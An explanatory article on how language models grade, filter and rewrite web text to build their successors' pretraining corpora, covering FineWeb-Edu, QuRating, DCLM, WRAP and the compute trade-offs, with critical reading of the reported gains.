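# Language models that filter, rewrite and mix the pretraining data of their successors

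## What does it mean for one model to prepare the next model's training data?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. This text, the pretraining corpus, comes mainly from the web. Much of the web is spam, navigation menus and copies of other pages, so developers have always had to select and clean the text. Since about 2023, they have increasingly given this work to existing language models. One such model (the curator model) grades web pages so that developers can discard the worst, rewrites pages in another form, or helps set the proportions of different sources. A new model (the successor model) then trains on the result.

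Using one model to prepare the next model's training data could create a loop, in which a better model prepares better data and that data makes the next model better still. Or the improvement might come only once, when developers adopt the method.

### Tokens, loss and compute

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The corpus in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens a word. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of one in ten gives a loss of 2.3, and one in five gives 1.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions,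 to reduce the loss.

Developers commonly compare two corpora by training a model on each and measuring validation loss, the average loss on text kept out of training. The comparison is fair only if both models are tested on the same text, since a model trained only on encyclopedia articles will have a low loss on encyclopedia articles. Even small differences in loss can matter. On the curves that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5 percent, and doubling the training compute lowers it by about 3 percent even if the developer uses the extra compute optimally. On that second curve, a data method that lowered the loss by 3 percent would help about as much as doubling the training compute.

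Benchmarks are sets of questions or tasks with known answers. They come closer to measuring what people want from a model, but they give developers little information about the small, cheap models used in most data experiments. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model of that name, notes that small models score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. The institute's team therefore measured the probability a small model gave to the text of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. This measure is also a loss, computed on benchmark answers, and it changes long before the share of correct answers does.

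An epoch is one full pass over a dataset. Developers rarely give every source the same number of passes. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which included 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but less than half of the filtered web pages, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020). Repetition stretches a small supply of good text, but *Olmo 3* cites earlier work in which returns fell off rapidly after a handful of repeats.

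Training compute follows a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3.1 × 10²³ operations. For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, the figure that Meta's Llama Team (2024) reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

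The rule applies to all tokens regardless of their content. Training on a token of spam takes the same compute as training on a token from a good textbook, so choosing better text can substitute for using more compute. Researchers measure this substitution with a compute multiplier. If a model trained on better data needs half as much compute to match the old recipe's performance, the multiplier is two. Data efficiency measures how many times less human-written text a method needs to reach the same loss. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a strict filter may save a lot of compute but discard most of the existing human-written text.

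### From web crawl to training corpus

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The *Olmo 3* team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 of its snapshots, running to the end of 2024. Crawlers have traditionally collected pages without regard to their value for training. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues, describes an experimental exception called Craw4LLM, which uses a model's score to decide which links to follow. Craw4LLM came within 5 percent of the best achievable pretraining result after visiting 21 percent of the pages.

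Text extraction strips each page of its code, menus and advertisements. Conventional software does this for ordinary web pages, but the choice of what to keep still affects the model. Meta's Llama Team removed formatting marks from the text because it found that they harmed the model. It kept the hidden captions of images because many sites display formulas as pictures and put the mathematics in the caption.

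Deduplication removes repeated text. The *Olmo 3* pipeline did this in three passes, none of which used a language model. The first searched for exact copies, which removed 67 percent of the documents then in the pool and left 12.8 billion. The second compared compact fingerprints of documents to catch near-copies, such as the same article under two different site headers, and left 9.8 billion. The third removed long passages that recurred across pages.

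Rule-based filtering may come before or after deduplication. For Olmo 3 it came before, and cut the pool from 252.6 billion to 38.8 billion documents. The rules are crude and take little compute. They drop pages that come from blocked addresses, are too short, have too many symbols or too few letters, or repeat themselves. Such rules make systematic mistakes. For example, *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, found that a standard rule against pages with few alphabetic characters, meant to remove garbled text, also discarded pages full of formulas. The team's conventional rule set would have kept 12.7 billion of 39.1 billion documents. They kept 34.2 billion by dropping five rules, loosening three, and exempting pages that a small model had labelled as mathematics, science or code. That small model had learned its labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so this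 seemingly mechanical step already relied on an earlier model's judgment.

In model-based filtering, a small model called a quality classifier scores every page, and pages below some threshold are removed. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500,000 documents, trained a model of 300 million parameters to reproduce the labels, and ran that model over the whole collection, which shrank from 34.2 to 23.2 billion documents. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz explain in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) that a small model is used because it costs less to run. Under the compute rule, reading takes two operations per parameter per token, because it needs only the forward pass. A model of 70 billion parameters that read the 8.1 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 web pool once would use about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly what it took to train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. A classifier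 of 110 million parameters, the size that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined, would need about a six-hundredth of that.

A model can help prepare another model's training data in ways other than grading text for quality. *Olmo 3* used Google's Gemma 3 models to find academic PDFs containing sensitive personal information. For web pages, it used examples to train a very simple classifier to recognize good text. Three of the four collections of good examples (OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat) consist largely of chatbot answers, so earlier models helped set the standard for web pages without grading any themselves.

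Rewriting is a newer, optional step in which a model restates a source document in another style or format. For *K2-V2* (2025), an open model of 70 billion parameters, developers used the much smaller Mistral-7B to turn web documents into about 950 billion words of question-and-answer pairs. They wanted every synthetic text to derive from an existing document, and otherwise used natural text for most of pretraining. Other developers rely on synthetic data more openly. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) lists large-scale synthetic data as one of the four main sources of its corpus, alongside web pages, code and PDFs.

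The last step is mixing. Developers choose the data mixture, which is the share of training tokens that each source or topic supplies. Mathematical web pages, for example, made up well under 1 percent of the Olmo 3 pool but 2.6 percent of the final mix. The team found such proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures and seeing which did well.

### Whose standard of quality?

Automatic quality filters existed before language models were used as graders, and the early ones reflected human taste. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish raw Common Crawl pages from a reference set of WebText, Wikipedia and books. WebText contained pages linked on the forum Reddit, where each link needed at least three points from other users' votes. A page therefore scored well if it resembled what people had chosen to write for Wikipedia, publish in books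 or recommend on Reddit.

The filter kept a page if a random draw exceeded one minus the page's score. The draws were distributed so that a page with a score of 0.9 had about a 42 percent chance of being kept, a page with 0.5 under 3 percent, and a page with zero about 0.2 percent. Using random draws instead of a hard threshold deliberately let some unusual pages through. Together with deduplication, the filter cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 percent. Meta still took a similar approach for its first LLaMA model (2023), with filters that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia or the pages it cites, as *Dolma* (Soldaini et al., 2024) summarises.

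The turning point came in June 2023 with phi-1, a small Microsoft model for writing Python code. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that most public code teaches little because it depends on other files or merely sets configuration values. They had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code files by their educational value for a beginner, then trained a classifier on those ratings to rate more than 35 million files. On a benchmark of short programming tasks, a model with 350 million parameters stopped improving at 12.2 percent after training on about 200 billion tokens of unfiltered code. Trained on the filtered code, the same model reached 17.7 percent in well under half as many steps. The comparison is clean but narrow, since it covers one programming language and a very small model. Adding under a billion tokens of textbook material written by GPT-3.5 raised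 the score to 20.1 percent.

Meta's Llama Team applied the method to a leading general-purpose model, Llama 3, using its direct predecessor, Llama 2, as the curator. The team wrote down its quality requirements, instructed the chat version of Llama 2 to decide whether sample web pages met them, and trained small classifiers on the answers. It built separate classifiers in the same way to find pages with code and with mathematical reasoning. Llama 3 in turn produced the grades used to build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used open corpus of educational web pages.

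People still help set the standard for training data. Someone at Microsoft decided to look for educational value, and someone at Meta wrote the requirements. But the standard used to consist of millions of separate human choices about particular texts, and now it can consist of a paragraph of instructions and a model's interpretation of them.

### Judge, writer and measuring instrument

An existing model can judge its successor's training data, write it, or be used to measure it, and what reaches the successor differs in each case.

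A model used as a judge only selects from existing text. GPT-4's ratings helped determine which code went into phi-1's filtered dataset, but GPT-4 wrote none of that code. Even a very capable judge cannot add a good explanation that nobody wrote, and its mistakes are pages wrongly kept or dropped.

When a model writes training data, its successor trains directly on its words and can pick up its errors, habits and knowledge. If the writer is the stronger model, part of any gain may come from distillation, in which a weaker model acquires ability by training on a stronger model's outputs. This makes the evidence much harder to interpret, because distillation can't help a developer that already has the best model, whereas putting the source text in a form that is easier to learn from might.

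The measuring instrument is a proxy model, a small model that developers train on a candidate dataset to see how well it performs. They don't use it to judge pages or generate text. It can be quite incapable, as long as the mixture that suits it also suits the large model. The proxies for *Olmo 3* had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens each, which by the compute rule is about one two-millionth of the compute used for the 32-billion-parameter model. Developers usually train proxies only for this purpose and then discard them, so they are predecessors of the final model only in a loose sense.

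### One-time and compounding gains

A one-time gain is an improvement developers get when they adopt a method, and it does not grow as the curator model improves. Suppose a developer has model A grade the web, trains model B on the best pages, and finds that B needed half the compute that unfiltered text would have required. The developer then has B grade the same web for model C. If B picks nearly the same pages as A did, C also needs half the compute of an unfiltered run. Every later model keeps this saving but does not add to it.

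A compounding gain recurs in each generation because a better model prepares better data for the next. Suppose instead that B selects pages better than A, so that its selection raises the factor from two to three, and C's raises it to four. Each increase then depends on the one before. Yang and colleagues likewise define self-improvement as a process that must be iterative and self-reinforcing. The increases may also shrink, with the factor going from two to two and a half and then to two and three quarters. How fast they shrink determines whether the factor keeps climbing or settles near a ceiling, and a simple numerical model can express this.

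In practice the cases are hard to tell apart, because successive models differ in much more than their data. Llama 3's largest model used almost fifty times the compute of Llama 2's. If it were also better at judging web pages, the extra compute might explain most of the improvement. Gains compound through data only if better data produces a better model at equal compute, and that improvement makes the model better at curating data.

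## How do filters trained on a model's judgments work, and what do they gain?

FineWeb-Edu is the best-documented filter of this kind, and later teams mostly copy it or try to beat it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, first built FineWeb, a cleaned collection of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The company's researchers then filtered FineWeb for educational text, and *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes their method step by step.

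Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model, graded 460,000 random pages from one snapshot from 0 to 5 for educational quality. It went through the criteria one at a time and added up points, which worked better than asking for a single overall grade. The prompt also focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts.

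The team then trained a small classifier to reproduce the grades. An embedding model converted each page into a fixed-length list of numbers representing its content, and the team fitted a linear regression, in effect one weight per number, so that the weighted sum came as close as possible to Llama's grade. They used 410,000 graded pages for fitting and 50,000 for checking. They then scored all of FineWeb with the classifier and kept every page whose score rounded to 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 percent of the total. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a later dataset also built from FineWeb. The team chose 3 as a compromise between performance on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and performance on others such as HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

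To test the result, they trained a 1.71-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens of each dataset. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects where guessing earns 25 percent, filtering raised the score from 33 to 37 percent. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, it raised the score from 46 to 57 percent. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for the next-best open dataset.

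Those are large gains, but they are concentrated in a few benchmarks. *MiniCPM4* (2025), the report on a family of small models for phones and laptops, repeats the comparison with a 1.2-billion-parameter model and nine benchmarks. FineWeb-Edu raised the average from 42.3 to 44.6, yet five of the nine scores fell, including CommonSenseQA by 2.8 points. The two halves of ARC rose by 9.4 and 10.8 points, while the average of the other seven benchmarks rose by only 0.05. ARC tests school-level science, so its gains roughly match the filter's prompt, which specified school-level knowledge.

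### Why a small model does the reading

As with the Olmo 3 web pool, having a large model read everything would have been far too expensive. Llama would have needed about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations to read all of FineWeb. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) estimates that a training run of 1.1 × 10²² operations takes 7,300 hours on H100s, the Nvidia chips most developers were then using. At that rate, Llama would have taken roughly 1.4 million H100 hours, while the small classifier took 6,000. At an assumed two dollars an hour, Llama would have cost $2.8 million and the classifier $12,000.

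Producing the labels took very little compute. If the 460,000 pages averaged 1,000 tokens each, Llama could have processed them in about 40 H100 hours at the same rate. The 6,000 hours were needed only once, and anyone can reuse the results. Those hours would have added about 0.02 percent to the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model.

Filters trained on a model's judgments reproduce them imperfectly. On the 50,000 held-out pages, the FineWeb-Edu classifier had an F1 score of 82 percent. F1 combines precision, the share of pages the classifier kept that Llama would also have kept, with recall, the share of Llama's picks that the classifier found. If the two are equal, Llama would have rejected nearly one in five of the pages that enter the dataset. The score measures only agreement with Llama, so a classifier that copied Llama perfectly would also repeat its mistakes.

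Others have reused this method with few changes. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies it to German. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct graded 500,000 pages separately for coherence, information value and educational quality, and the team trained a small regression model on each set of grades. They also tried two smaller models as judges, which did worse on average.

### Comparing pages in pairs

A grade from 0 to 5 is coarse, and it is only meaningful if the judge applies the same scale to every page. Choosing the better of two texts may be easier. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 on ten documents they had ranked by writing style. The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with theirs when it graded the documents singly, and 0.79 when it compared them in pairs. Those correlations correspond to roughly nine and five disagreements out of 45 possible pairs.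 Ten documents is a tiny test, though research on human essay marking supports the same conclusion.

They then had GPT-3.5 compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four criteria: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. Since models tend to favour one position in a pair, it saw every pair in both orders. To turn the comparisons into scores, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

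P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two texts. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of one point gives 73 percent, and a gap of two gives 88. Nobody observes the scores directly. Instead, a model of 1.3 billion parameters reads a single text and outputs a number, and training adjusts the model until the differences between its numbers reproduce GPT-3.5's preferences. If p is the confidence with which GPT-3.5 chose B, and P the probability from the formula, the quantity that training reduces is

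−p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P)

The finished model can score any page alone. This matters because a corpus of a billion pages contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

Wettig and colleagues also sampled pages instead of applying a hard threshold. A page's chance of selection was proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the page's score and the temperature τ sets how strict the filter is. When τ is near zero, the filter selects only the top pages, and when τ is very high, it picks almost at random. The best results came with τ = 2, on scores scaled to a standard deviation of one. This setting is gentle, since a page two standard deviations above the average is only about 2.7 times as likely to be selected as an average one.

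For the test they selected 30 billion tokens out of 260 billion and trained models of 1.3 billion parameters. Random selection gave an average of 44.9 percent over ten tasks. Selecting by educational value gave 46.7, and random selection with 50 percent more training gave 46.8, so the compute multiplier here was about 1.5. Selecting by writing style added only 0.1 points over random selection.

The rating took 520 H100 hours, and each training run took about 200. A filter that saves 100 hours per run would need more than five runs of this size, or a single much larger one, to save as much compute as the rating used.

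Pages *about* schools and universities also received high ratings for educational value even when they taught nothing, and English Wikipedia articles scored higher than those in other languages although the prompt told GPT-3.5 to disregard language. *Edu-QuRating* (2026), which applies the same pairwise method to several educational criteria, also instructs the judge to disregard language, along with text length and the order of presentation.

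### Choosing the examples

Both designs start from a model's judgments of particular pages, but DataComp-LM (DCLM) shows that a filter can work without them. Li and colleagues built DCLM as a testbed that fixes the pool of web text, the training code and the evaluation, and varies only the choice of data. This makes it the best source for comparing filters, since rival datasets usually come with different models, training recipes and budgets.

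The main comparison used models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 28.8 billion tokens. The score is an average over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100.

| Filter | How it ranks pages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | No ranking | 27.5 |
| PageRank | Likelihood that other pages link to the page | 26.1 |
| SemDedup | Drops pages with similar content | 27.1 |
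| Classifier on embeddings | Resemblance to good examples | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | A language model's answer on whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | How well a small model predicts the text | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | How often the right word is among a small model's top guesses | 29.2 |
| fastText | Resemblance to good examples | 30.2 |

The best-scoring filter, fastText, is also the crudest method in the table. It scores a page using only its words and pairs of neighbouring words, which capture almost nothing of the page's argument, yet it beat the method that asks a language model about each page directly. Li and colleagues could do little to measure how much scores vary between repeated runs, so the gaps of a few tenths in the middle of the table mean little. The 2.7-point gap between fastText and rules alone is less likely to be noise.

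Much of the DCLM classifier's gain came from the choice of training examples. It learned from about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages and half good examples. For the good examples, Li and colleagues combined OpenHermes 2.5, one of the collections of chatbot answers later used for Olmo 3, with highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. These replaced the kind of reference set behind GPT-3's filter. Models of 6.9 billion parameters scored 41.0 with the new examples and 37.5 with the GPT-3 mixture. The DCLM classifier therefore selects pages that resemble chatbot answers or Reddit explanations, whereas the FineWeb-Edu classifier selects pages that Llama would be likely to rate highly.

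Stricter filtering also helped. Keeping the top 20 percent of pages gave 38.7, the top 15 percent 39.8 and the top 10 percent 41.0. None of these runs was long enough to use up the filtered text, but a developer with far more compute would have to train on it more than once.

Li and colleagues also compared their finished dataset with FineWeb-Edu. After 280 billion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8 percent on MMLU with their data and 37.3 percent with FineWeb-Edu. That gap is bigger than the one between FineWeb-Edu and plain FineWeb, but it can't be attributed to the filter alone because the datasets also differ in text extraction and deduplication. To check whether a filter tuned to questions and answers had raised the score by letting in pages that contain MMLU questions, the team removed every passage it could match to one and trained again. The score rose slightly, from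 51.8 to 52.7 percent.

Until recently, people chose a filter's training examples by intuition and then tested them with an expensive training run. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) used a shorter test. They took a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and trained it on another 10 billion, with 30 percent from a candidate set of examples and 70 percent from the usual mixture. They judged the candidate set good if the model improved more than it did on the usual mixture alone. Each test took about 110 H100 hours, against 1,200 for training a similar model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Candidates that passed included pages that a language model had graded highly, the same chatbot answers and Reddit posts that DCLM used, real textbooks, and textbook-like material written by models. The team trained a fastText classifier on these examples, and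 it can score 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs and no GPU.

*MiniCPM4* used this filter for a production model. The new selection averaged 45.9 on the nine benchmarks, compared with 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 42.3 for FineWeb. The improvement was broader than FineWeb-Edu's, with eight of the nine scores above FineWeb's and the ninth only 0.15 below. The report also claims that its model matches Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with 22 percent as many training tokens, but by then the team had added synthetic data and changed much else, so that result is weak evidence for the filter.

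Wang and colleagues also tested a small feedback loop, using the classifier's own selections as training examples for its next version. The first round helped, but later rounds added nothing, and some made the resulting language models worse. *MiniCPM4* describes the same procedure as continuous improvement, but the earlier account is more specific and less favorable to the method, so it deserves more weight. The test was narrow because the classifier kept learning from its own selections and no better language model was introduced. Still, repetition alone clearly wasn't enough. In their analysis, the quality of the original examples mattered most.

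### What a strict filter selects

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual explanation for these results, and it mostly failed. That explanation is that a filter finds web pages resembling the good examples, and that training on such pages is the best substitute for having more good examples.

They trained a classifier on each of several sets of good examples and used it to keep ever smaller fractions of a large web corpus. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on each selection, then measured its accuracy on the easier half of ARC and its loss on the good examples. If the filter makes the selected text more like the examples, both measures should improve together.

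Accuracy generally improved as the filter got stricter. But for every set except ARC itself, the loss fell at first and then rose. For two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web.

An ideal classifier trained to tell good examples from ordinary web pages ranks a page by how common such pages are among the good examples, divided by how common they are on the web. Suppose encyclopedic prose makes up 20 percent of the examples and 10 percent of the web, while step-by-step explanations make up 5 percent of the examples and 0.1 percent of the web. The ratio is 2 for the prose and 50 for the explanations. A strict filter keeps the explanations and throws out the prose, even though prose is four times as common in the examples the filter is meant to imitate. A model trained on the filtered data sees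 hardly any encyclopedic prose, so its loss on that kind of text goes up.

Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by sorting one set of good examples into tenths by the classifier's score. As the filter tightened, loss fell steadily on the top tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth. A method designed to match the whole set gave a lower loss on the good examples than the classifier did, but worse benchmark accuracy when those examples came from a general collection of instructions. The classifier was in effect discarding the weaker good examples, and this improved benchmark accuracy.

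Another of their experiments used the filter twice. They kept the top 20 percent of the web, used it as a new and practically unlimited set of good examples to train a second classifier, and kept the top 1 percent. A model trained on the 20 percent reached 50.1 percent accuracy, and one trained on the 1 percent reached 53.8. This shows that more text like the good examples isn't always the best training data. But it is weak evidence for repeated filtering, because the second selection was also twenty times stricter, and a single pass at 1 percent might have done as well.

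These filters may not measure "quality". Nait Saada and colleagues propose a criterion: a cleaner dataset is higher quality if training on it beats training on the dirtier data even when the models are evaluated on the dirtier data. Documents with scrambled words mostly meet this criterion, since a model trained on less scrambled text also does better on more scrambled text. Classifier scores showed no such pattern, which suggests to them that the scores track style and subject. The paper's title attributes the gains to removing noise, but that doesn't seem to be the full explanation. As the filter got stricter, accuracy kept rising even after loss on the good examples had started to increase, so past a certain point the filter seems to be selecting data that resembles the benchmark. The models were very small, and most of the evidence comes from a single test.

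Larger experiments show the same split, however. In *QuRating*, taking only the pages with the highest educational value gave the same 46.7 percent on benchmarks as the gentler version, but perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on general text rose from 9.0 to 10.6. That filter saved a third of the compute when judged by benchmarks but did harm when judged by loss. *The FineWeb Datasets* found that models trained on plain FineWeb were better at predicting general web text and Reddit, while those trained on FineWeb-Edu were better on Wikipedia, academic papers and code. A compute multiplier for filtering therefore means little unless the test is specified.

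### Wikipedia style

A classifier that reads a few hundred words and scores them with only a linear formula may well learn the style of educational writing more easily than its substance. To study this problem, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B, a large open model, restructure 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles while keeping their information. They scored both versions of each page with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two Nvidia classifiers trained on other models' labels.

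All three scored the Wikipedia version higher. The FineWeb-Edu average rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the Nvidia averages from just under 1.2 to about 1.6. More importantly, 6 or 7 percent of pages (the paper gives both figures) went from rejection to acceptance by FineWeb-Edu at a threshold of 3. That is a substantial share, since the filter normally keeps only about 9 percent of FineWeb's tokens. Average scores rose in each of the 26 subject areas the two researchers examined, so the effect wasn't limited to one kind of page.

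Some of the error may come from the original judge. When human raters applied the FineWeb-Edu rubric to 100 documents, their grades averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. But the raters were master's students, and the researchers had picked the documents from those whose scores changed most after restructuring, where one would expect more judging errors. The gap could be much smaller for ordinary pages.

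The higher scores may be correct, because restructuring a messy page can make it more educational by putting the point first and clearing away clutter. Qwen may also have added or dropped material despite its instructions, a risk that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge. Training one model on the pages that got in only after restructuring and another on pages that got in unchanged would settle whether the higher scores are deserved, but they trained no models. They did show that anyone who wants a page in the next training corpus can improve its chances by changing its form, which is a weakness if that person is a propagandist.

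### One filter for many languages

Most languages have too little good text to train their own classifier, so it would help if a filter trained on one language worked in another. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, tested this with an embedding model that places texts with similar meanings close together, even across languages. They trained small classifiers on the model's embeddings, filtered web text in French, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic, and trained 1-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens of each selection.

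One test used a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic to filter French text. The resulting model had an average accuracy of 41.5 percent, compared with 40.9 percent using a classifier trained on French and 39.5 percent using no filter. The gap between the two classifiers is too small to show which is better, because changing the random sample of examples can shift the French result by as much as 0.8 points. Both classifiers improved on unfiltered text by more than that margin.

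A classifier trained on many languages at once did better than the single-language version in Spanish (38.6 against 37.5 percent), Chinese (42.4 against 41.9) and Arabic (37.6 against 37.1), and slightly worse in French. The paper reports a gain of 1.2 points for French, but that compares a multilingual filter keeping 15 percent of pages with a French one keeping 10 percent. Much of the difference came from keeping more pages, which alone raised the multilingual filter's result from 40.6 to 42.1. The best threshold evidently depends on the language. In Arabic, where good text is scarcer, keeping only the top 10 or 20 percent and repeating it gave worse results than keeping 56 percent.

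It is less clear what transfers. Turki and colleagues hoped to find a property of good writing common to all languages, such as dense information or sound logic. They concede that their classifiers may have learned formatting instead, since the good examples contain Wikipedia layouts and chatbot data templates in every language. They argue that formatting would still work as a guide to useful text. Part of the filters' benefit may also come from the choice of examples. The pool contained questions from MMLU and another exam collection, Include, and versions of both were among the eight French benchmarks. Those exams account for nearly two-thirds of the French-trained filter's advantage over unfiltered text.

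## How is web text rewritten for pretraining, and what does it gain?

Filters as strict as those of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM leave so little text that a developer with enough compute to train on 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat the same pages many times. Rewriting produces new training text from pages the developer already has. It can also recover useful facts from pages that a filter would reject for clutter or bad grammar, and present them in forms that are rare on the web, such as questions with answers.

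### One passage in three forms

Suppose a crawler finds this (invented) passage on a baking blog:

> HOME | RECIPES | SHOP. Ok so my sourdough starter FINALLY works!! took 9 days not 5 like my book says, kitchen was freezing tho (16C). 50g flour + 50g water every morning. day 4 it stank of nail varnish and i nearly binned it, dont!! 3 comments | Share

A model asked for encyclopedic prose might write:

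> A sourdough starter is a mixture of flour and water in which wild yeast and bacteria grow. In a kitchen at 16 °C, a starter fed 50 grams each of flour and water a day takes about nine days to become active. It may smell of nail varnish around the fourth day, but this does not mean that it has failed.

This version keeps the quantities, temperature and timing but drops the menu, the blogger and the book. The model added the mention of yeast and bacteria from its own knowledge, and it turned one baker's experience into a general rule that the blogger never claimed.

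As questions and answers, the passage might become:

> How long did the starter take to work? Nine days. Why did it take longer than the five days given in the book? The kitchen was cold, at 16 °C. Should you throw away a starter that smells of nail varnish? No.

This version still mentions the book but omits the feeding amounts. The second answer also presents as fact a cause that the blogger only hinted at.

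A table keeps every measurement and adds nothing but labels:

| Detail | Value |
|---|---|
| Flour per feeding | 50 g |
| Water per feeding | 50 g |
| Feeding time | Every morning |
| Kitchen temperature | 16 °C |
| Time until active | 9 days |
| Time given in the book | 5 days |

It loses the smell, the advice, and any connection between the cold and the delay.

Models that rewrite web text can make crude mistakes. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample in which Mistral-7B, a small open model, turned an advertisement for a Porsche cooling part into questions and answers. The advertisement said the part had "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". The model wrote a question about the stock unit's cooling area and answered it with that same phrase, which describes the new part. When the same model rewrote the advertisement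 as an article, it added that the part was "an ideal choice" for Porsche owners.

### Rewriting a page or writing a textbook

Microsoft's phi models used another kind of synthetic text, textbook material that a model writes from memory. Cosmopedia is an open collection of such text, with more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the open model Mixtral-8x7B. The topics may still come from web pages. Kang and colleagues, for example, had a model draft the outline of a ten-chapter book from a web page and then write each chapter from the outline alone, so the facts in the chapters come mostly from the model.

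A model that rewrites web text can take its facts from the page, whereas one that writes textbooks must supply them itself. In principle, then, a rewriter needs no more factual knowledge than the model that will train on its output.

Textbooks may help partly because they condense information. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, tested this in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025). It trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half of them always from the same good web text. When the other half repeated that text, the model averaged 45.5 percent on 14 benchmarks. It averaged 46.7 when the other half was plain summaries of the text, and 47.1 when it was Cosmopedia (elsewhere the paper gives 46.8 for both). Summaries made with a one-line instruction thus gave most or all of the gain that the textbooks did.

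### WRAP

Rewriting for general pretraining began with Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP). *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024), from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, introduced the method. The team had Mistral-7B paraphrase passages from C4, an older and lightly cleaned web corpus, and limited each passage to 300 tokens because the model tended to lose information from longer ones. They tried four styles: language for toddlers, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult prose, and questions with answers. The successor trained on equal parts original and rewritten text so that it would still learn to handle the typos and odd formatting of real pages.

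In the main test, Maini and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters for 300 billion tokens. A model trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 plus question-and-answer versions of the same text averaged 47.9 percent over 13 benchmarks, compared with 45.8 percent for one trained on 170 billion tokens of C4 alone. About a quarter of that gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They suggest that the rewriter may have corrected such errors. If so, the successor acquired some knowledge from the rewriter, although they describe the method as changing only style.

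"Rephrasing the Web" reports that WRAP made training about three times faster. Its figures for prediction are less consistent. It gives the improvement in perplexity on the Pile, a collection of text from many fields, as more than 10 percent in the abstract and about 50 percent in the body. On C4, perplexity got slightly worse, as one would expect of a model that spent half its training on other text.

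The form of the rewritten text mattered. In a smaller experiment, models trained on C4 plus question-and-answer rewrites averaged 47.1 percent over the 13 benchmarks, compared with 44.4 percent for C4 plus Wikipedia-style rewrites. Most of these benchmarks consist of questions, so some of the advantage may come from practice with the format. Models trained on copies of pages with words deleted at random or replaced by synonyms had much higher perplexity than WRAP models, so simply altering the text wasn't enough.

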